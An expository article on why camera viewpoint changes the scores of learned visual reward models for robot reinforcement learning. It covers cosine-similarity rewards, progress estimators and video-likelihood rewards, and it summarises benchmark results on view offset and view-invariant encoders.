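# Camera viewpoint and learned robot rewards: why rewards change when the camera moves, and how view-invariant encoders steady them

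## How a robot's reward is computed from camera images

A reward model is a learned function that scores images of a robot's behaviour. A training algorithm uses the score as a reward and adjusts the robot's controller to earn more of it. The approach has spread quickly, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods based on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. One such model can judge many tasks from a camera feed and a sentence of instruction. But the image depends on the camera's viewpoint (its position and orientation relative to the scene) as well as on what the robot has done, so moving the camera can change the score even when progress on the task has not changed. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem.

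The fault matters because of what the reward does in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the robot is in some state (where its joints and the objects around it are, and how they are moving), takes an action (a motor command) and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that picks the action, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

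r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nothing else in this objective specifies the task. If the reward is wrong, the policy gets better at the wrong thing.

In a simulator, the reward is often easy to write down because the program has exact coordinates for everything. To get a bowl onto a plate, a programmer can reward the robot for reducing the distance between them and add a bonus once the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. On a real table, someone has to add sensors or tracking software to get those coordinates, and for folding a towel it is hard to say which coordinates would be enough. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), real-robot projects have instead relied on people to label each attempt by hand or on engineers to tune a brittle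 reward function through long trial and error. This work starts again with every new task. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robots, calls reward functions in complex physical settings notoriously difficult to engineer by hand.

The easiest reward to specify is a sparse one, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARVL* that sparse rewards make exploration hard, because a policy that never succeeds can't tell which of its failures came closest. A dense reward gives a graded score at every step. Most robots already carry a camera, so a network that could compute this score from camera images would remove much of the work of designing a reward.

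### Encoders and embeddings

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of nearly 200,000 numbers, almost none of which means anything alone. An encoder is a network that turns the image into a much shorter list called an embedding, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The encoder's training determines which images get similar embeddings.

Much of the early work on visual rewards uses CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a model trained on images and text together. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and their embeddings have the same length and lie in the same space. Training on pairs of images and captions pulls each image and its own caption towards the same direction in that space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The training objective has no term for viewpoint, so two photographs of one scene from opposite sides get similar embeddings only to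 the extent that similar captions lead to it.

Visual rewards built on such networks come in three main kinds, depending on whether the network computes a similarity, an estimate of progress or a probability.

### Similarity to an instruction or a goal image

The simplest visual reward measures the angle between two embeddings. If u is the embedding of the current camera image and v the embedding of the instruction, the reward is their cosine similarity:

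r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula with CLIP and prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, and a human rater judged whether each trial succeeded. The humanoid succeeded in every trial at five poses, including kneeling and the splits, and in 64% of trials at putting its hands on its hips. It failed every trial at standing on one leg and crossing its arms. Only the largest public CLIP model produced rewards good enough for learning these poses.

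In the paper's notation, the image encoder receives ψ(s), where s is the physical state and ψ maps states to images. The reward is a function of the state only while ψ is fixed, and ψ depends on the camera, the lighting and every surface in view. One of the paper's smaller experiments shows how much the image can matter. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley, the usual line-drawing graphics gave a poorly shaped reward and training failed. The researchers then added realistic textures to the car and the mountain without changing the physics. With the textures and a correction that discards parts of the embedding irrelevant to the goal, the agents solved the task every time for most settings of the correction.

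A picture of the finished task can replace the sentence describing it. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets its goal from a video generator and takes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current observation and the goal. This avoids having to match words to pictures, but the robot's camera viewpoint now has to match the viewpoint of the goal image.

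Designers often add a similarity score to a sparse reward rather than using the score alone. Zhou and colleagues give the usual form, in which the total reward is the task reward plus the vision-language model's score multiplied by a weight, ρ. An error in the score therefore changes the total by ρ times the size of the error.

### Predicted task progress

Cosine similarity has no fixed value for the start or end of a task. Newer reward models instead estimate how far the physical task has advanced, from 0 at the start to 1 when it is done.

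Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, present a reward model of that name. It takes an instruction and the video so far, and returns for each frame a progress estimate between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. Underneath is Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with about four billion parameters. The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, assigns each a probability qᵢ, and the progress score is the average of the bin centres zᵢ weighted by those probabilities:

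p = z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + … + z₁₀q₁₀

The training labels take almost no work to produce. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the halfway frame counts as half done whatever it shows. That rule makes no sense for failed attempts, so the designers added a second objective, in which the model compares two videos and picks the one that better carries out the instruction. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task, and others pair a video of the right task with a video of a different one. In another set, the worse video is a section of a good demonstration with part of it played backwards, to teach the model that undoing work should lower the score. A third objective trains the model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, which the designers chose partly for variety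 of viewpoint. However, none of the three objectives penalises the model for scoring the same moment differently from two cameras.

Reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores as rewards raised a real Franka arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of robot time. The arm had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Robometer was also used to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so people stepped in only to reset the scene. It doesn't measure contact forces or the firmness of a grasp, so its scores can reflect a bad grip only once the consequences are visible.

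RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, gives a coarser reward. It takes the instruction and the video of a whole attempt and returns a whole number from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). The team fine-tuned versions with four and eight billion parameters on about 45,000 scored examples. Recorded robot data consist mostly of successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil or by cutting a successful video short. On a WidowX arm, with rewards from the larger model, a drawer-opening policy improved from 10% to 80% success and a pick-and-place policy from 5% to 50%. With rewards from a person, the policies reached 90% and 75%.

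Lee and colleagues also compared each reward model's error on held-out videos with the success of the policy it trained. Across three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy success. Three tasks is a small set, but the result is a reason to take reward errors seriously even when a model looks adequate on average.

### Likelihood under a video model

The remaining approach needs neither an instruction nor progress labels. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, first train a network on videos of experts doing the task, so that it assigns a probability to each possible next frame given the frames before it. They then freeze the network and reward the robot for producing frames that it rates as probable:

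r = ln P(next frame | the last few frames)

VIPER gives a high reward to behaviour that resembles the expert videos and a low reward to unfamiliar behaviour. It adds a bonus for exploration, since otherwise the policy can settle early on a dull but predictable routine. VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks without any task reward. A related method, Diffusion Reward, uses the negative of a video model's prediction uncertainty as the reward, so predictable behaviour again scores higher.

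The formula covers the whole frame, so pixels that are irrelevant to the task can disturb the reward. In the video game Pong, the expert recordings used to train the video model contained only games in which the opponent had no points. When the opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard showed a digit that was absent from the training data, the reward became noisy and the agent played erratically. Play was generally more stable when the researchers masked the scoreboard during the video model's training. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel in the frame, not just the few that show the score.

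### What the camera contributes

The standard description of a camera has two parts. The extrinsic parameters give its viewpoint: three numbers for position and three for orientation. The intrinsic parameters describe how it forms an image, and the most important is the focal length, which engineers working with digital images express in pixels. In the simplest model, which ignores lens distortion, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it appears at a distance of

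x = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length. The field of view is the angle of the scene that lens and sensor take in. For an image W pixels wide,

f = (W / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)

so a wide field of view means a short focal length and small-looking objects.

Calibration estimates these camera parameters, typically from pictures of an object whose dimensions are known. If someone knocks the tripod after calibration, the camera's actual position will differ from the estimated one, and this difference is the calibration error. Robometer and RoboReward don't take camera parameters as input, so moving the camera only changes the image they receive. AnyviewMeter gives the reward model both the images and the geometry of each camera's rays.

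Robots commonly use fixed cameras beside the workspace and cameras mounted on the wrist. A fixed camera's viewpoint should stay the same throughout training. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so its extrinsic parameters change at every step, and calibration has to combine the mounting position with the arm's joint readings. The wrist camera is close to the action but may miss it entirely. *Robometer* used external cameras for most of its training data, according to its appendices. It excluded one large dataset's wrist recordings because their view was too narrow and often didn't show the object in the gripper, but it kept those from DROID, whose wrist cameras have wide-angle lenses. A policy and its reward model can use different cameras. In the bowl experiment, the Franka arm had one camera to its left and one on its wrist, and the policy's inputs included the wrist image.

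Turning the camera a few degrees can move an object in the image further than the robot's task does. A camera with an image 256 pixels wide and a 60° field of view has a focal length of 128 / tan 30°, or about 222 pixels. Suppose the camera is fixed and the robot pushes a cube 1 metre in front of it 10 cm sideways, which might be the entire task. The cube moves 222 × 0.10 / 1, or about 22 pixels, in the image. If the cube stays still and the camera turns by 8° instead, an object at the centre of the image moves 222 × tan 8°, or about 31 pixels, and everything near it moves roughly as far. A turn of just under 6° would produce the same 22-pixel shift as the push.

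Changing the lens does not help, because the focal length scales both shifts by the same factor. With a 90° field of view, the cube's 10 cm move shifts it about 13 pixels in the image, and the camera's 8° turn shifts it about 18. Distance makes the problem worse, because with the original lens and the cube 2 metres away, the 10 cm move shifts it only 11 pixels, while the 8° turn still shifts it 31.

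Sliding the camera 10 cm sideways, without turning it, is harder to spot. The cube at 1 metre then shifts by 22 pixels, just as it would if the robot had pushed it. The background reveals the camera's movement, because a wall 3 metres away shifts by about 7 pixels, whereas it would have stayed still if only the cube had moved. Narrowing the field of view from 60° to 50° has a different effect, leaving the centre of the picture in place and moving everything else about 24% farther from it.

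These shifts are large compared with the regions into which a reward model divides an image. In AnyviewMeter, which builds on Robometer, the vision network divides a 256-pixel image into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each 32 pixels across. The 8° turn moves the middle of the scene by almost one cell, and the robot's push moves the cube by about two thirds of a cell. A shift in pixels need not change the reward, because a network can in principle learn that a sideways shift of the whole image gives no information about the cube. It has to learn this from its training data, and the loss functions of Robometer and RoboReward do not directly enforce it.

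## What it means for a reward to depend on the viewpoint

Let r(s, v) be the score that a reward model gives to a physical state s when the camera has viewpoint v. If the score measured task progress and nothing else, changing v would leave it alone. The view offset is the amount by which the score changes instead:

view offset = r(s, v₂) − r(s, v₁)

with the same state s in both terms. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, put the requirement more generally: a progress score has to be equal for any two situations that are the same as far as the task is concerned, including two that differ only in camera viewpoint. They show that similarity to a goal image generally breaks this rule. If two such situations give different pictures, some goal images will be closer to one picture than to the other. The similarity can still carry information about progress, as they acknowledge,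 but it mixes progress with other things.

During a robot's attempt the state and the viewpoint can both change from one step to the next, from s and v to s′ and v′. The change in the score then has two parts:

r(s′, v′) − r(s, v) = [r(s′, v) − r(s, v)] + [r(s′, v′) − r(s′, v)]

When the state and the camera viewpoint both change, the change in reward is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of the change in state, scored from the old viewpoint, and the second is the view offset, the effect of moving the camera while the state stays the same. The training algorithm receives only the total. Separating the two parts requires scoring the same state from two viewpoints, using a simulator, a second synchronised camera, or a robot that stands still while the camera moves.

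Reward drift is a view offset that lasts or slowly grows, as when a camera has shifted on its mount. Reward jitter is rapid change in the reward caused by changes of view rather than task progress. The same offset can produce drift if a system switches to another camera and stays with it, or jitter if it switches back and forth every few frames. An offset can also occur without any fault in the encoder, as when one camera shows a cube that the arm hides from another.

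Many reward models, including Robometer, take a video clip as input, so for them s and v stand for sequences. After a knock moves the camera, the input mixes frames from the old and new viewpoints, and the offset may keep changing as new frames come in.

The literature has no fixed usage for these terms, and some papers use similar ones for problems that can arise without any camera movement. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses "reward drift" for a distortion in a language model's reward caused by differences between people's preferences. *RewardVerse* (2026) uses "scalar drift" when a video-scoring model's scores bunch together or sit higher or lower than human ratings. Ji and colleagues use "scale drift" when the total progress over an attempt depends on how finely one cuts the video into steps.

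### A moved camera, a wrong record and a sudden switch

Three camera faults are easy to confuse. The camera may have moved since the reward model was trained, its recorded position may be wrong, or the view may change suddenly because someone knocks the camera or the system switches to another one. Which fault matters depends on what the reward model takes as input.

Robometer and RoboReward receive no camera position, so a wrong entry in the calibration file does not affect them, but moving the camera or suddenly switching views can change their scores. AnyviewMeter uses the recorded position, so a wrong entry gives it false geometry even when the image is perfect. Tu and colleagues say its sensitivity to real calibration errors is not yet established.

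A single knock to the tripod can cause all three faults at once.

In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in recorded camera positions affect a policy, rather than a reward model. Their policy takes camera positions as input along with the images. On 16 simulated tasks, they left the images unchanged and added random errors to the positions, keeping each error fixed throughout an attempt. Errors with a standard deviation of 20 mm and 2° on each axis lowered average success from 52.6% to 52.1%, and errors of 50 mm and 5° lowered it to 50.4%.

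Physically moving the cameras hurt an image-only policy much more. π0.5, the policy VersaCamVLA builds on, fell from 48.9% to 32.9% when the researchers moved each camera to a random place up to 90° around the workspace. These moves were far larger than the falsified errors, so comparing the two results doesn't show which fault matters more.

Calibration errors of a few centimetres seem realistic. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) compares the camera positions recorded in the DROID robot dataset with estimates from an automatic method. In the 14 of 20 scenes where the method worked, the two differed by 4.4 cm and 3.9° on average, though the difference alone doesn't show which was wrong. The 4.4 cm falls between the average displacements at Han and colleagues' two noise levels, which work out at about 3 and 8 cm. According to *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action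 Policy* (2025), cameras in real-world datasets are often poorly calibrated, and the resulting error grows with distance. At 1 metre, a 3.9° rotation shifts a point by almost 7 cm.

*Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) calibrated its camera once and reused the result in all its real-robot experiments. Vibration and measurement error occasionally shifted the points the system projects onto the image, without noticeably hurting performance. But this system and VersaCamVLA are both policies, which can correct a slightly wrong motion at the next step. A reward model's error goes straight into the training signal, so a reward model may not tolerate such shifts as well.

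Zhou and colleagues tested sudden viewpoint changes by switching to a random camera every five steps of a successful attempt. The reward from the unmodified vision-language model swung widely with the switches. They relate the test to camera jitter and calibration errors on real robots. If a reward model does not take the camera's position as an input, a calibration error can affect the reward only if the camera is physically somewhere other than intended.

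### How a change of view can outweigh progress

A small example shows how this happens with a cosine reward. Suppose an encoder gives each image the three-number embedding (p, 1, w). Here p is task progress, the 1 stands for everything in the scene that stays the same, and w depends only on the viewpoint. The instruction's embedding is (1, 0, 0), which points exactly along progress and has no view component. The cosine similarity between the two is

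r = p / √(p² + 1 + w²)

Let w be 0 from camera A and 1 from camera B.

| Task progress p | Reward from camera A | Reward from camera B | View offset (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.447 | 0.333 | −0.114 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.469 | −0.131 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 | −0.130 |

At the halfway point, switching from camera A to camera B lowers the reward from 0.447 to 0.333. Camera A would give 0.333 at p = 0.35, so the switch looks like losing about 15% of the task. Subtracting a constant would not remove the offset, because it changes as the task goes on.

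If the robot advances from p = 0.5 to 0.6 while the system switches from camera A to camera B, the reward falls from 0.447 to 0.391, even though the task has moved forward. In the two-part formula above, progress contributes +0.067 and the view offset −0.124. From camera B, the robot has to reach p = 0.71 before the reward returns to 0.447. In general, it needs √(1 + w²) times as much progress to get the same reward, which is 1.41 times here. Rewards that camera A gives beyond p = 0.71 can't be matched from camera B, where even the finished task scores only 0.577.

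The view component w affects the cosine similarity only through the normalisation. It adds nothing to the numerator, because the instruction embedding is zero in that component, but it makes the other embedding longer, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Scaling every embedding to length 1 beforehand would not remove the effect, because a larger w would still take up a larger share of the embedding.

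Zhou and colleagues derive the same effect for embeddings of any size. Let e be the whole embedding and N a part of it that is unrelated to both the instruction and the task signal. If N grows in length by a small amount γ, the reward changes by approximately

−γ · r · ‖N‖ / ‖e‖²

When this loss is larger than the gain from progress, the reward falls as the robot approaches its goal. In the example, at p = 0.5 and w = 1, that happens whenever w grows more than four times as fast as p.

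Real instructions are probably at least slightly related to the view, and a small overlap can reverse the sign of the offset. With the instruction (1, 0, 0.2), switching cameras at p = 0.5 raises the reward from 0.439 to 0.458, even though the robot has done nothing.

The size of w in a real encoder has to be measured. Zhou and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings of images from five simulated tasks and three viewpoints, and the points grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so w can't be measured from it, but it suggests that the view component is not small. Robometer and RoboReward don't compute a cosine, so this mechanism doesn't apply to their final scores. Their offsets come from what their networks learned about viewpoint.

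### Four measures and what they miss

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the score and true task progress. It needs progress labels and a score that runs from 0 to 1, so it can't be used on a raw cosine. It also doesn't separate view offsets from other mistakes. A model whose scores are 0.1 too high from every camera has the same error as one whose scores are 0.1 too high from one camera and 0.1 too low from another.

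Rank correlation over time measures whether the scores put the moments of a video in the right order. Kendall's version takes every pair of moments, adds 1 if the score and true progress order them the same way, subtracts 1 if they order them oppositely, and divides by the number of pairs. Tu and colleagues use this version and note that stretches of constant progress limit its maximum. If the last 8 frames of a 32-frame video all show the finished task, 28 of the 496 pairs are ties, so even perfect scores get a correlation of only 0.94. Spearman's version converts both sequences to ranks and correlates those.

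Neither version detects an offset that stays constant through the video. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of a task's successive steps and asked them to place another image on a scale from start to finish. When that image came from a different camera, GPT-5's score error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, while its rank correlation (on a scale where 100 is perfect) stayed at 89.4.

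A model can also get a high rank correlation just by tracking elapsed time. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will agree with the frame order of a successful demonstration. For this reason, the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) considers tests on failures, reversals, plateaus and recoveries necessary. In Tu and colleagues' real-robot tests, the original Robometer's rank correlation on reversed clips was between 0.32 and 0.53, depending on the task, compared with an average of 0.68 over all four kinds of clip.

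Cross-view spread is the standard deviation of a model's scores for one physical state over several cameras, usually averaged over many states. In the toy example at p = 0.5, it is 0.057, half the offset between the two cameras. It needs no progress labels, so researchers can also compute it on failed attempts whose true progress is unknown, but it doesn't measure errors that all cameras share. On a simulated cube-picking task, Tu and colleagues found a spread of 0.041 to 0.057 for a version of Robometer they had fine-tuned on images alone. The model's mean absolute error was 0.099 to 0.117, so a good part of the error would have remained even if the cameras had agreed perfectly. The spread also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score halves the spread without improving the model.

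Relative reward change avoids the problem of scale by expressing the change as a percentage of the reward before the camera moved. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new reward model, DiTaR, with earlier ones. In one simulated button-pressing video, a 1.25-fold camera zoom changed the mean reward by 1.4% for DiTaR, 33.5% for Diffusion Reward, 42.2% for the progress estimator ReWiND and 314% for VIPER.

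These percentages depend on where each reward's zero lies. In the toy example, switching cameras at p = 0.5 changes the reward by 25%. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the offset unchanged but reduces the relative change to 8%. VIPER's reward is the logarithm of a probability, and the zero of that logarithm has no special meaning for the task, so its 314% does not necessarily mean that VIPER was seven times as unstable as ReWiND. Averaging over a whole video can also hide jitter, because rises and falls cancel out.

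### Stability and sensitivity together

A reward model that returns 0.5 for every image has zero cross-view spread and zero relative reward change, but it is useless because the robot gets the same reward whatever it does. Its mean absolute error can still seem reasonable. If true progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error is 0.25. Tu and colleagues measured 0.28 to 0.30 for the original Robometer on single-camera videos of a cube-stacking task, though the progress labels for those videos need not be evenly spread.

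Rank correlation does expose a constant score. Kendall's version gives 0, and Spearman's is undefined because it divides by the variation in the scores, which is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the rank correlation for a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was undefined when the task's steps were given as text. They attribute such failures to scores that collapse onto a few values.

Ji and colleagues formally require small changes that matter to the task to produce distinguishable scores, a property they call micro-resolution. They discarded a candidate measure of a robot's efficiency because it gave the highest possible score to a robot that did nothing. The measure was 1 divided by the sum of the progress score's total movement and a small constant.

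Li and colleagues test the same reward models for stability and sensitivity. The stability test changes only the camera, so a good reward should barely change. The sensitivity test keeps the camera fixed and disturbs the execution, by shuffling sections of a successful video or duplicating frames so that nothing new happens, and a good reward should fall. With duplicated frames from Bridge, a dataset of real robot videos, DiTaR's reward fell by 21.1%, while VIPER's rose by 7.0% and Diffusion Reward's by 0.9%.

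Comparing how much a reward changes when the camera turns and when the video is shuffled is a stricter test than measuring either effect alone. On videos from the MetaWorld simulator, turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward by 28.3%, about as much as shuffling sections of the video, which lowered it by 28.9%. ReWiND did worse: the camera turn changed its reward by 55.0%, while shuffling lowered it by only 15.9%. On real-world videos, the camera turn changed DiTaR's reward by 4.3% and shuffling lowered it by 7.0%.

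## How much learned rewards change when the camera moves

Researchers have measured how viewpoint affects general vision-language models, dedicated reward models and CLIP, the encoder behind many of the simplest visual rewards. Nearly every model's output changed with the viewpoint. In the mildest cases the reward changed by a few per cent, and in the worst the model ranked progress less accurately than chance. Some of the tests isolate the effect of the camera much better than others.

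### Judging progress from another camera

In the broadest comparison of general models, Zhang and colleagues showed 14 models a demonstration, given as a series of key frames labelled with percentage progress, and asked them how far the task had progressed in one extra image. The extra image comes from the camera that filmed the demonstration in the same-view condition and from a different camera in the cross-view condition. The whole benchmark, which also has conditions with written steps instead of key frames, contains 3,325 images from 240 trajectories on four kinds of robot. It interpolates true progress between key frames, so an image halfway between the 40% and 60% frames counts as 50%.

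The table gives the results for seven of the models. Error is in per cent, and rank correlation is Spearman's, calculated within each trajectory and multiplied by 100.

| Model | Error, same view | Error, cross-view | Rank correlation, same view | Rank correlation, cross-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
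| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B (trained for this task) | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

GPT-5's scores became less accurate across cameras but ordered the moments of each task just as well, as they would if the new camera shifted them all in the same direction. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error nearly doubled, and its rank correlation fell to 50.7, so it often scored a later moment below an earlier one. Used as a reward, its scores would regularly penalise a robot for making progress.

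The researchers built ProgressLM-3B by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 45,000 examples of progress judgements. Training cut the error by more than half whether or not the camera changed, but it didn't narrow the gap between the two conditions. Changing the camera added 4.2 to the error before training and 4.9 after. Training did make the order of the model's scores more stable, reducing the loss in rank correlation across cameras from 14.1 points to 4.7. This improvement came in the second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate scores. After the first stage, which used worked examples, the model still lost 16.2 points.

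The final model also failed to answer more often when the camera moved. Models in this benchmark may reply "n/a" if the image doesn't fit the demonstration, and ProgressLM-3B wrongly did so for 0.1% of same-view images and 11.7% of cross-view ones. For InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, the rate rose from 0.5% to 51.3%. An "n/a" reply gives no score to compare with the correct one, so the cross-view errors of these two models probably leave out some of the hardest images. For a reward model, replying "n/a" may be better than guessing, but the training algorithm then needs another reward for that step.

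One result suggests that the visual encoder isn't always what fails. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find the closest key frame first and then judge whether the image came before or after it, the model's cross-view rank correlation rose from 50.7 to 77.1, though its same-view correlation fell from 83.9 to 78.9. The weights were unchanged, so the embeddings must have held more information about order than the model's direct answers reflected.

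The design has two weaknesses as a measure of view offset. The paper doesn't specify whether the same-view and cross-view images show the same moments of the same tasks, so some of the gap could come from one set being harder. The models also have to match each image to a demonstration from a particular camera, which is closer to scoring against a goal image from the wrong viewpoint than to scoring a video against a written instruction. Models that use no reference pictures, such as Robometer, might do better or worse. ProgressLM-3B was trained on different tasks from those in the test, but both sets come from the same four robot platforms, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar camera arrangement.

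### Newer models on real robot videos

The off-the-shelf models in that benchmark date from 2025. In their November 2026 survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues tested a newer set, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside Robometer, RoboReward and other dedicated models. Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, with up to three cameras filming each attempt. Annotators marked whether each view shows enough to judge the task. For 347 views that don't, the researchers compared a model's scores with its scores for a sufficient view of the same attempt, using the same moments and labels for both.

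The test checks once a second whether a model's score rises and falls with the true state of the task. Results are given as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and for falls. For rises, F1 combines the share of reported rises that are real with the share of real rises that are reported. About nine in ten changes in the full benchmark are rises, so a program that always outputs "rising" gets 0.474 regardless of its input.

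The poorer view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators, and by at least 0.04 for 15 of them. When the general models were given each video as a sequence of frames, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.618 to 0.557, GPT-6.1 Sol from 0.559 to 0.491 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.560 to 0.531. Robometer fell from 0.582 to 0.527 and RoboReward from 0.254 to 0.189. GPT-6 Luna and RynnValue-8B, a model that predicts the time left until the task is done, had the largest drops, at 0.129 each. Even the best of the newer general models lost about as much as Robometer.

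The few models that barely changed are not necessarily accurate. PRIMO-R1 only fell from 0.431 to 0.426, but it had little accuracy to lose, since both scores are below what the always-rising program gets on the full benchmark.

Like a rank correlation, this test can't detect a constant offset between camera views, because each video comes from a single camera. A separate example from the benchmark shows how scores can differ between views. In it, a robot successfully opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. PRIMO-R1's final scores were 1.00 and 0.33. One version of Robo-Dopamine, which scores the change between two states, instead ended higher on the wrist view.

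An offset of 0.96 is close to the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1, but the wrist camera was facing the front of the drawer and didn't show the opener going in. A low score is reasonable for that image, even though it is a bad reward for that robot. The whole comparison has this problem because the researchers chose the poorer views for what they fail to show. The drops in macro-F1 therefore combine the effect of missing evidence with any tendency to score the same evidence differently from another angle.

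A smaller test by the same group largely avoids this. Some evaluators take several camera views and treat one as primary. On 18 clips, the researchers changed which camera was primary and compared the predicted directions with those from a repeat run on identical input. For all seven evaluators, the share of changes on which predictions agreed was 0.10 to 0.49 lower after the swap than in the repeat run. Where a model receives every camera in both runs, nothing has become hidden, so the disagreement must come from how the model uses its views. Eighteen clips are too few to tell which model is worst.

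### Shifting and turning the camera

Li and colleagues' tests come closer to the definition of a view offset, because they keep the execution fixed and alter only the picture. Li and colleagues compare four reward models. VIPER and Diffusion Reward use video prediction, ReWiND estimates progress, and their own DiTaR scores how well a video fits learned task dynamics, using an embedding designed to leave out irrelevant visual detail. The table gives the size of the change in reward as a percentage of the reward for the unaltered video.

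| Change to the picture | Videos | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted | MetaWorld | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Camera turned 8° | MetaWorld | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Strong lighting change | MetaWorld | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Camera shifted | Real robot | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Camera turned 8° | Real robot | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
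| Strong lighting change | Real robot | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

DiTaR's reward changed least in every row, but it is still far from invariant. On MetaWorld, a modest camera movement changed it by about a quarter. Lighting also changes rewards, sometimes more than viewpoint does. VIPER's reward changed more with lighting than with either camera change, on both sets of videos. ReWiND showed the opposite pattern, and on real videos a shifted camera changed its reward six times as much as the lighting did.

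These percentages depend on where each reward has its zero, so comparisons between models in the same row are only rough. Comparing the same model across rows is safer. DiTaR's reward changed about a sixth as much on real videos as on MetaWorld. One possible reason is that 95% of its training data came from real robots and only 2.5% from MetaWorld. But VIPER's reward also changed much less on real videos, while the change in ReWiND's reward under the shift stayed at about 60%. The real clips may have been easier for some models, or the same nominal camera change may have altered them less.

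Differences in training data also complicate the comparison between models. Li and colleagues trained VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND on expert videos of the particular simulated tasks, but trained DiTaR on a broad mixture, mostly from three large robot datasets with different robots, scenes and camera positions. A model that has seen many cameras may learn to ignore some of their differences whatever its design. To find out how much of DiTaR's advantage comes from its design, someone would have to train all four on the same videos and repeat the camera tests.

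On videos from another simulator, ManiSkill, the researchers turned the camera by increasing angles and compared DiTaR with ReWiND alone. They report how many times larger ReWiND's relative change was:

| Camera turn | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

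DiTaR does better at every angle, but the ratios don't show how fast either reward deteriorates. A ratio of 5.2 could come from changes of 52% and 10%, or of 5.2% and 1%. DiTaR's advantage also varies with the videos. For the same 8° turn, the ratio in the earlier table is only 1.9 on MetaWorld but 7.0 on real videos.

The turns in this series are synthetic. Software can imitate a pure rotation quite well because turning a camera about its optical centre produces no parallax. The shift of a point in the image doesn't depend on its distance, so the program can warp the old picture into the new one, but it can't recover what was outside the old picture. With a 60° field of view, a turn of 8° leaves about 15% of the new image's width without data, and a turn of 32° leaves about 53%. At the larger angles, part of the measured change may therefore come from how the software filled the gap. A change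 of position is harder to imitate because it produces parallax and uncovers things that were hidden behind near objects. The real clips are recordings, so their shifted versions presumably come from image processing as well.

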